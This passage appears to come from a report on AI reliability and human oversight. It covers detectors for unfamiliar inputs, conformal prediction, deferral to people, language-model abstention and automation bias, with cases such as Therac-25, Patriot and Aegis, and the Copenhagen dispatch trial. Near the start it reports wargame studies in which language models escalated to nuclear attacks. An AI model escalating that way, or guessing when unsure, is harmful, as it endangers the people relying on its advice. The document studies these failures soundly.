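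League and Dawson point out that running the same model more times won't show whether its advice is good, because each run has the same bias. They also report that in their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of how the simulated war had gone. Repeating history is a shortcut that would be little help in a crisis without a precedent.

### From players to advisers

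The criticism from Panda and Reddie is weaker when applied to AI advisers, because a government considering them needs data about language models. But the models in these games were players whose moves took effect at once. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A real leader could ignore a model's proposal, ask for another or call the other side, and none of these studies measures how often that would happen. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

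The studies suggest that a single answer is a poor guide to what a model would recommend. A staff officer using a model as an adviser should therefore ask the same question several times, reorder the options, and remove the deadline or the other country's name to see whether the advice changes. If it does, the facts of the crisis don't determine the answer. Consistent advice may still be wrong, as Gemini's example in the benchmark shows.

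Such checks cover only one side's adviser. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Payne had GPT-5.2 play against itself, and after 40 turns neither side had gone beyond a nuclear signal. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland and ended after 19 turns. Each result comes from a single game, but they are consistent with the arithmetic for the strait. A government that tested GPT-5.2 against a copy of itself would have seen a long, fairly peaceful stalemate, and it would not know which model the other government was using.

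## Can a system tell that a situation is beyond it?

A staff officer can put the same question to a language model several times and distrust advice that keeps changing. Engineers would like to build such a check into the system, so that it handles familiar cases and passes the rest to a person. The dam's controller would then run the gates through ten years of light rain and call the duty engineer when the great flood begins. To do this, it needs a score that is higher for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones, and a threshold above which it calls her.

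### Ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar cases uses the system's own confidence. If even the most probable answer has a low probability, the system refers the case to a person. This fails when confidence stays high on inputs far from the training data, as it did in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

Converting a network's scores into probabilities also discards information. Suppose a network scores two possible answers at 12 and 6 for one case, and at 7 and 1 for another. The lead is 6 both times, so the confidence is 99.8% both times. But networks tend to give higher scores overall to familiar cases, and the energy score makes use of this:

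energy = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the possible answers, and an input with lower energy is treated as more familiar. The two cases have energies of about −12 and −7, so the second looks less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a network's confidence was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which it had never learned to recognise. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

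Energy can mislead too. In the earlier dam example, the score for opening the gates exceeded the score for keeping them shut by three times the water's height in metres above its usual mark. If the score for keeping them shut is always zero, the energy is −0.7 at the usual mark and −9 when the water is 3 metres above it. Since lower energy is taken to mean a more familiar situation, the record flood would look more familiar than an ordinary day.

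Distance scores compare a new case with the training data directly. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the readings usually vary and which of them rise and fall together. For two readings, a and b, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, and with a correlation of ρ between them, it is:

distance = √((a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²))

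Suppose rainfall and inflow at the dam have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average in a given hour, the distance is 2.1, because heavy rain normally brings high inflow. If rainfall is two standard deviations above average and inflow is two below, the distance is 8.9, which might mean the storm has destroyed the gauge. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists another method, which keeps the training cases and measures the distance to, say, the tenth nearest. For images, both methods usually work with features, the numbers a network computes just before it scores the possible answers.

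Engineers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. If five controllers propose opening the gates by 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43 cm, the standard deviation is 1.4 cm. If they propose 15, 30, 60, 80 and 95 cm, it is 30 cm, which is reason to call the engineer. But copies trained on the same records can make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that copies with highly correlated solutions produce a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is wrong.

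### How well the scores work

Researchers usually report a measure called AUROC. As *Combine and Conquer* (2024) explains, it is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar case as more familiar than a random new one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on two of the networks, for new images that resemble the training images and for new images that are clearly different.

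| Score | ResNet-50, similar | ResNet-50, different | ViT-B/16, similar | ViT-B/16, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 62.4% | 79.0% |
| Distance to nearest stored cases | 68.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance (improved version) | 74.7% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 93.3% |

On ResNet-50, the improved Mahalanobis distance puts about one pair in 20 in the wrong order when the new images are clearly different, and one in four when they are similar. Shin and Kim's addition raised the scores of all 18 detectors on similar images, but the best combination on their three main networks still scored only about 82%.

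Part of this gap comes from how the test sorts its images. The image collections come from a standard benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which sorted them into "near" and "far" for these networks by how hard they were for detectors. On smaller sets of images, which it sorted by content, the gap shrank or vanished. For a network that knew ten kinds of object, highest class probability scored 88.0% on similar images and 90.7% on different ones. For one that knew a hundred, it scored slightly higher on the similar images, at 80.3% against 77.8%. How similar images look to a person is therefore an imperfect guide to what a detector will miss. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that strong detectors can do unexpectedly badly on simple inputs such as sensor noise, so a network might mistake the output of a broken camera for a known object.

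Outside image recognition, the same tools can fail almost completely. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tried 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. They held back one group of materials at a time, such as carbides or cubic crystals, and tested whether the detectors flagged it. Across 264 combinations of task, network and held-back group, the best detector averaged 53.1%. Even a program trained with the right labels averaged only 54.3%, so the networks' features often contained little information about what was new.

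But in 111 of the 264 combinations, the network predicted the held-back materials no worse than the familiar ones, so failing to flag them would have done little harm. The detectors did somewhat better at flagging wrong predictions, which matters more in practice. Yu and colleagues compared discarding the flagged predictions with discarding predictions at random and with the ideal, discarding the worst ones first. The detectors closed between 14% and 37% of the gap between random and ideal.

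Disagreement among copies has a mixed record too. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a group of image networks on heavily corrupted pictures. Their accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, and a measure of their disagreement rose almost fivefold, as it should. But their average confidence was still wrong by about 21 percentage points, up from less than one. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three copies of a program that outlines tumours in brain scans disagreed 23% to 31% more when researchers badly distorted the scans, while a single copy's confidence barely moved. On networks of linked records, however, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that five copies improved on one by less than 3%.

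### Training a detector on past surprises

A water authority with records of a few great floods might use them to train its detector. Lee and Kang (2026) show in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that the results of such training can be misleading. They trained detectors with examples of unfamiliar images, then tested them on other images from the same collection and on images from a collection not used in training.

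A detector with no such training had an average AUROC of 89.1% on networks that knew 1,000 kinds of object. With training, a simple linear detector reached 98.9% on the collection it had seen but only 91.7% on a new one, losing about three-quarters of the gain. For networks that knew a hundred kinds of object, training raised the score from 80.8% to 94.5% on the familiar collection but lowered it to 74.7% on a new one. The detector had mostly learned to recognise one collection. Likewise, a detector trained on floods from the spring thaw might recognise the next thaw but be worse than an untrained one at noticing a November storm.

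Choosing a single constant on a separate set of unfamiliar images caused no such inflation. An adjustment this small seems safe, but a detector can't learn much about floods from it.

### What no detector can learn

Better detectors will raise some of these scores, but detection also has theoretical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can learn from familiar cases alone to detect every kind of unfamiliar case. They count a method as successful if its error approaches the lowest possible as it gets more training data, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar cases are.

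One obstacle is that a situation beyond the system can produce the same data as a familiar one. A zero from the upstream gauge may mean a dry day or a broken gauge, and a detector given only that reading can do no better than assume whichever is more common. Records from a working gauge don't show how often gauges break, so the detector can't learn which is more common from them, however many dry days they cover.

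Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Suppose two valleys have the same ten years of records, which never show water above 1 metre. In one valley, levels of 1 to 2 metres are routine during the spring thaw but happened not to occur in those years, while in the other they occur only when a landslide has blocked the outlet. A detector with these records has to treat 1.5 metres the same way in both valleys, so it will be wrong in one. More years of records might distinguish these two valleys, but any finite set of records fits infinitely many possible valleys. Fang and colleagues proved the result for detectors of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended it to detectors of any complexity in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

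They also proved that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar cases under extra assumptions. One is that every unfamiliar case lies at least some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then flag anything at least that far from all its records of familiar cases. It will never miss an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms will become rarer as the records cover more of the familiar range.

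This assumption is reasonable for a network trained to recognize animals that receives a photograph of a house number. It is much less reasonable for a record flood, which passes through every ordinary water level as it rises, or for an enemy who tries to disguise a missile launcher as a farm trailer. Detectors may still be useful, but the theorems show that a developer who promises to catch unfamiliar cases must be assuming something about them, and a buyer can ask what that assumption is.

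### Doubt about the answer

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that neither a low class probability nor a large distance is the same as a case being unlike the training data. A low class probability means that the network does not clearly favor any class it was trained on, and a large distance means that the features it computes for the case are unusual.

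A network trained only to tell cats from dogs might classify an aeroplane confidently, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. A network can also be uncertain about a photograph of two familiar objects, because either label would be correct. Detectors based on uncertainty could barely tell such photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 60%.

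Training more copies doesn't solve the problem. As the training data grows, the copies become more alike and may agree about aeroplanes as well as about cats. Larger models help because they learn more features. But even a detector trained on the largest model's features, with labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set.

The objection is right about what the scores measure, but scores of 85% or 95% on clearly different images show that uncertainty and distance often accompany unfamiliarity. Uncertainty is also useful to know about in itself. An engineer would want a call about a familiar case that the controller is likely to get wrong, but would not need one about an unfamiliar case that it handles well.

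### Answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction lets a system give a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the sets just large enough to contain the right answer a chosen percentage of the time.

Suppose an ambulance service uses a program to rate emergency calls as low, medium or high urgency. The service takes 999 past calls that the program did not learn from and whose correct ratings are known. It ranks the probabilities that the program assigned to the correct ratings from highest to lowest. If the 950th is 15%, the program's answer to a new call will be the set of ratings with a probability of at least 15%. For a call with probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the set contains only "low". For one with 70%, 20% and 10%, it contains "low" and "medium", and the service might refer that call to a dispatcher.

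If the new call comes from the same distribution as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. So the chance that it lands in the first 950, and that the set contains the correct rating, is at least 95%. This holds for any program, even a bad one, though a bad program will often produce sets with all three ratings.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all calls. If an unusual kind of stroke makes up 1% of calls, the program could leave out the correct rating for all of those patients, include it for 96% of everyone else, and still meet the 95% target.

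It also lapses when new cases are drawn differently from the old ones. After an earthquake, callers describe collapsed stairwells and the smell of gas. If the program gives "high", the correct rating, a probability of 5% for such calls, it will leave that rating out every time. The calculation is still correct, but it assumes that the new call is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which is no longer true. The service could correct for this if it knew how much more common each kind of call had become, but it can't give extra weight to a kind that is absent from the 999.

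Conformal methods are still useful for setting a detector's threshold. The service can guarantee that the detector will flag no more than about 5% of routine calls, because future routine calls should resemble past ones, but it can't guarantee what share of unfamiliar calls the detector will catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) uses the approach to make benchmark results more conservative. This lowers a typical AUROC by about one point, which is small compared with the differences between one collection of images and another.

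### Learning to defer

A detector takes no account of whether the person would do any better. In learning to defer, developers train the system on records of people's decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it learns who tends to be right about which cases. The system hands over a case when:

chance that the system is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + cost of asking

Suppose the program has a 10% chance of rating a call wrongly, a dispatcher has a 4% chance, and the service considers her time worth 3 percentage points of error. The program should refer the call to her, because 10 is more than 4 plus 3. If the program's chance of error were 6%, it should rate the call itself, even though she is more accurate. A strange call need not go to her either if she is as likely as the program to rate it wrongly.

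This is a better rule than referring every call that looks odd, but the system has to learn its own chance of error and the dispatcher's from past cases. For a call unlike any of those, it may be as wrong about when to defer as it is about the rating. The dispatcher's accuracy can also change with her workload. Records of how well she did with three referrals an hour are no evidence of how she would do with three hundred.

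### Can language models decline to answer?

A language model can state its confidence in words or decline to answer, with no separate detector. Whether it should decline depends on the cost of mistakes. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores zero, then answering pays only when:

chance of being right > c / (1 + c)

On a quiz with no penalty for errors, a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Developers who train or test a model without a penalty for errors therefore reward guessing, which is bad in a model that advises people in emergencies.

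The rule also needs a reliable estimate of the chance of being right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether language models' stated confidence can stay calibrated when inputs differ from the training data, or when a user words the prompt to mislead them.

Models that reason at length don't necessarily decline to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. It counts an answer as declining if the model expresses serious doubt or points out what is wrong with the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signals in such models that distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even though the models did not decline the unsolvable ones. This is more hopeful than finding no such signals, because developers may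 be able to use them.

Instructions can also help. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), language models struggled to decline to answer, but they did significantly better when strictly told to decline if unsure and when asked to reason step by step. More powerful models benefited more. All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 decline. An unanswerable exam question is also easier to recognise than an emergency with a plausible but wrong answer.

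### Ten novel calls, then an earthquake

Suppose the ambulance service receives 10,010 calls in a week, of which 10,000 are routine and 10 are unlike anything the program has learned. Its detector flags 5% of the routine calls and 80% of the novel ones:

10,000 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.80 = 500 + 8 = 508

The dispatcher gets 508 referrals, of which 8 are novel, or about one in 64. The other two novel calls never reach her. An 80% catch rate is optimistic. Li and colleagues found that scores such as highest class probability and energy missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar ones. At that rate, the dispatcher would see about 504 referrals and at most 4 of the 10 novel calls.

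The workload is at least manageable. The 508 referrals are spread over the week at about three an hour. If each takes three minutes, they take up about nine minutes of every hour.

Then an earthquake strikes, and 2,000 calls arrive within an hour, 1,800 of them unlike the training data. With the same detector and the same threshold:

200 × 0.05 + 1,800 × 0.80 = 10 + 1,440 = 1,450

After the earthquake, one dispatcher would need more than 72 hours to clear the 1,450 referrals, and the program would rate another 360 novel calls without any check. In an ordinary week, a better detector would save her time by raising fewer false alarms. But only 10 of the earthquake referrals are false alarms, so a perfect detector would add to her work by sending her 1,800 calls. Waymo's remote staff faced the same kind of backlog, on a smaller scale, during the San Francisco blackout.

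Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but it would leave the program to handle more calls unlike those it was trained on. Extra dispatchers would help, but the service would need about 70 more within the hour. It therefore has to decide in advance how to treat waiting calls, for example by treating each as urgent until someone has looked at it. With 1,450 urgent calls and perhaps 40 ambulances, that default would no longer help crews decide where to go first.

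But an unfamiliar hour is much easier to detect than a single unfamiliar call. If all 2,000 calls were routine, the detector would flag about 100 of them, give or take 10. Even a detector that caught only 15% of the novel calls would flag 280, far too many to be chance if the flags are independent. The program could then alert a supervisor once, instead of sending her colleagues 1,450 questions. She could stop the automatic ratings and send crews to search the damaged area street by street, without waiting for anyone to assess each call.

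## When does a human in the loop catch the error?

An alert to the ambulance supervisor helps only if she can still change what happens. She needs enough time to respond, information that doesn't come from the program, the skill to judge it, and the authority to overrule the program. An official procedure can put her in the loop without giving her any of these.

### Enough time

To stop an error, a person has to get through four steps before the harm becomes irreversible:

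seeing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If the ship's defences need 20 seconds to launch an interceptor and hit the missile, the crew has 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. An officer who takes 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 12 to understand it, 8 to decide and 3 to press the button has 2 seconds to spare. If she also wants 6 seconds to recheck whether the object is climbing or descending, she runs out of time.

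At 750 metres per second, the missile arrives in 20 seconds, so the defences have to start immediately and the officer has no time. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in under 17 seconds, which is too soon even for the automatic defences. A radar that detected it at 20 km would give the defences just enough time but leave the officer only 2 seconds.

People can control defences against such fast missiles only by setting limits beforehand. The officer could allow automatic fire for the next ten minutes, in one sector of the sky, at objects approaching faster than 600 metres per second. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so the minimum speed would protect it even if nobody recognised it, provided that the radar measured its speed correctly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging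 Technology, describes a mode of this kind in the US Navy's Aegis system. In that mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. The officer may have hours to choose the criteria, but she doesn't know which aircraft will appear.

Sometimes a person should stay out of a fast decision. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 jet from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that pilots should, according to the flight manual, try to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy can repeatedly test a routine task like this, so the example is weak support for automating a fast decision about something new.

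*Hands on the Trigger*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defences. The exception for defences is necessary because a missile at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 km in five seconds. In other cases, five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to find out whether a barracks has become a clinic. The rule's main benefit might be to make automatic attack the exception instead of the default.

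The time available for each decision also depends on how many decisions arrive at once, as the queue of waiting robotaxis in San Francisco showed. Spare staff would shorten such a queue, but people who step in once a year get little practice. For work that can wait, an organisation can instead limit the machine's output to what its staff can check properly, as a military planner can by shortening a list of buildings. This doesn't work for an ambulance service after an earthquake, because it can't limit the number of calls.

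### Why people stop checking

A person with plenty of time can still miss an error by trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. The machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to continue. Operators did this dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and the messages rarely meant anything. By the time software faults caused overdoses, operators were in the habit of pressing P. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

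The habit of approving without looking is hard to break because approval is nearly always right. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and an approver sees 100 cases a day. She meets a mistake about once every ten days, and if she approves everything without looking, she is right 99.9% of the time. Making the program more accurate gives her even less practice at noticing errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

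Knowing a product well doesn't keep a person attentive either. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot, which helps with driving but requires the driver to stay alert. He wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and other controls. The road-safety regulator began investigating the update four months later, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita wrote in November 2024 that its effect was not yet clear.

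### Following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

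People who knew least about AI switched their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Reliance on AI therefore seems to rise with moderate knowledge of it and fall with more. Some of the advice was right, so a switch wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, so they probably had little to lose by taking advice.

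To count actual errors, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to it, compared with 18% for the public. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

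The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. The estimates of 8% and 18% allow for this difference and for the cadets' greater knowledge of AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the study can't establish this, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public.

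The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The paper says the rounds it counted were those in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

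In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Real systems often show the machine's answer first, and people may follow it more readily when they have not yet committed to one of their own.

### Ignoring a correct alarm

Too little trust in a machine can also lead to deaths. In Copenhagen, a program analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, which require immediate resuscitation. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the program that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the program detected a possible arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

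Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no faster with alerts, taking about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Yet across all the calls it processed, the program detected 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the trial, it also raised its alerts about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest.

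About four in five alerts were false, which probably helps explain the small benefit. The program also didn't explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so a dispatcher couldn't tell what had prompted an alert. She could only keep questioning the caller.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without alerts, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The trial also included only arrests that the program had flagged, so it can't show whether dispatchers became less careful when no alert appeared, which could be the more dangerous effect. The program was unavailable for a quarter of all calls, so dispatchers still needed to be able to work without it.

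The alerts might have been more useful if the service had sent an ambulance after every alert by default and recalled it if further questions showed that the alarm was false, instead of waiting for the dispatcher to believe the program. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that heeding every alert in the trial would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra dispatches for each additional recognised arrest.

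The service can reverse a decision to send an ambulance, because the ambulance can turn round. This arrangement would work less well after an earthquake, when ambulances are scarce. The trial did not test it, and the calculation doesn't show how many more people would have survived.

### When information gets lost between person and machine

The Copenhagen program processed the same call the dispatcher heard, but a chatbot receives only what its user types, so the user has to provide the right information as well as judge the answer.

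*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then listed what might be wrong and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

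The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but in about 69% of cases when they conversed with participants. Participants who had used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers and did worse than people without a model.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

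The models also didn't improve people's decisions about what to do, since participants chose the right course of action in about 43% of cases with or without a model. Even on their own, with the full scenario, the models were right in only 56.3% of cases, so people who followed their advice perfectly would still have made many mistakes.

The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may ask better questions. But a developer would have to test them with real people to find out. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the scores were higher and only weakly related to the results with real people. The tests of ChatGPT Health used complete written cases, so they did not measure this loss of information.

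### A source that doesn't depend on the machine

An approver who sees only the machine's output has little basis for rejecting it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a 2025 review, write that the designs that best counter automation bias encourage people to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

A targeting program could lock its "approve" button until the reviewer enters the date of a recent photograph she has examined herself. A second screen showing the same database entry would not count as a separate source. An ambulance dispatcher could ask the caller for information the program has not yet received.

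Nobody can look for a second source in the 30 seconds before a missile arrives. For decisions this fast, designers have to provide one in advance, for example by showing a separate sensor's altitude reading next to the machine's recommendation.

### Enough skill to know when the machine is wrong

A second source is useful only to someone who can interpret it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

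Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same set-up and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Ideal choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
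| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, so both are wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45) and 5% of the birds. Someone who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would get everything else right. People came close to this with the birds, but with the reviews they did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

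In the analysis, two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and showing them an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. Dividing the task so that the AI does only the parts it does better than people might work, but only three of the experiments tried this, and their combined result was inconclusive.

The experiments date from before mid-2023, but later studies of doctors show a similar pattern. Bean and colleagues cite one in which physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

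In an unfamiliar disaster, nobody knows beforehand whether the person or the machine will do better, and a person may have to notice that a normally better machine has started to make mistakes. These results therefore don't mean that emergency services should simply use whichever is better.

Specialists can sometimes catch a model's errors. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination of doctor and model led to fewer errors overall. In one case, AMIE described a feature of the heart that the scan report did not explicitly mention. The cardiologist could catch this because she had the report and knew how to read it. Because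 the cardiologists counted the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5% may leave out some that nobody noticed.

### Keeping the skill

People can lose skills when a machine does most of the work. Automation has made flying much safer, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that it also gives pilots fewer chances to take control in difficult conditions. They may then be less able to do so when it matters most.

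New equipment can also make existing skills less useful. In August 2017 the US Navy ship John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

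Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, with retraining and retesting after major changes where necessary. They base this on past accidents rather than a trial comparing crews with and without such standards. Regular practice without the machine would also help people keep skills they rarely need, though it takes working hours and can be risky outside a simulator.

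### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are similar enough to show how much depends on the organisation using them. Both can automatically identify approaching aircraft and missiles, then either recommend that a person fire or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared how the two services used these modes.

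Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. A researcher quoted in the paper argues that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

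Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to review how Patriot crews worked. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". These were his concerns when the review began, not its conclusions.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, helped lead the Army's internal work on the problem. CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank that published his *Patriot Wars*, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. If so, telling crews to be more vigilant would have addressed only some of the causes.

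The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A training manual from 1991 warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. But the Navy already preferred human judgement in 1988, when the crew of the Vincennes, under extreme stress, misread correct data and shot down an airliner.

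The same manual contains a dangerous default. If time is short and the correct friend-or-foe response does not arrive, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." This rule could endanger an airliner with a broken transponder even if a person made every decision.

The comparison shows that the same technology can leave a person with a lot of influence or very little, depending on training, staffing and rules. It can't show which approach is safer, because the two services had different missions and the paper examines individual accidents rather than accident rates.

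### Authority to refuse

A person who notices an error must also be able to act on it. In Britain, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 postmasters, who ran local post offices. They could dispute the system's figures but could not overrule them. The Post Office trusted the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of its postmasters were thieves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe this as automation bias, although the system did not use AI.

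Formal authority to overrule an AI system may not be enough if using it is difficult. Suppose a reviewer can approve a target with one click but has to write a report to reject one. On a busy day, she has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Her organisation could instead require a written reason for each approval and none for a rejection. That would suit an irreversible strike, but not an ambulance service, where refusing to send help is usually the more dangerous mistake. In both settings, the easier choice should be the one that people can still correct afterwards.

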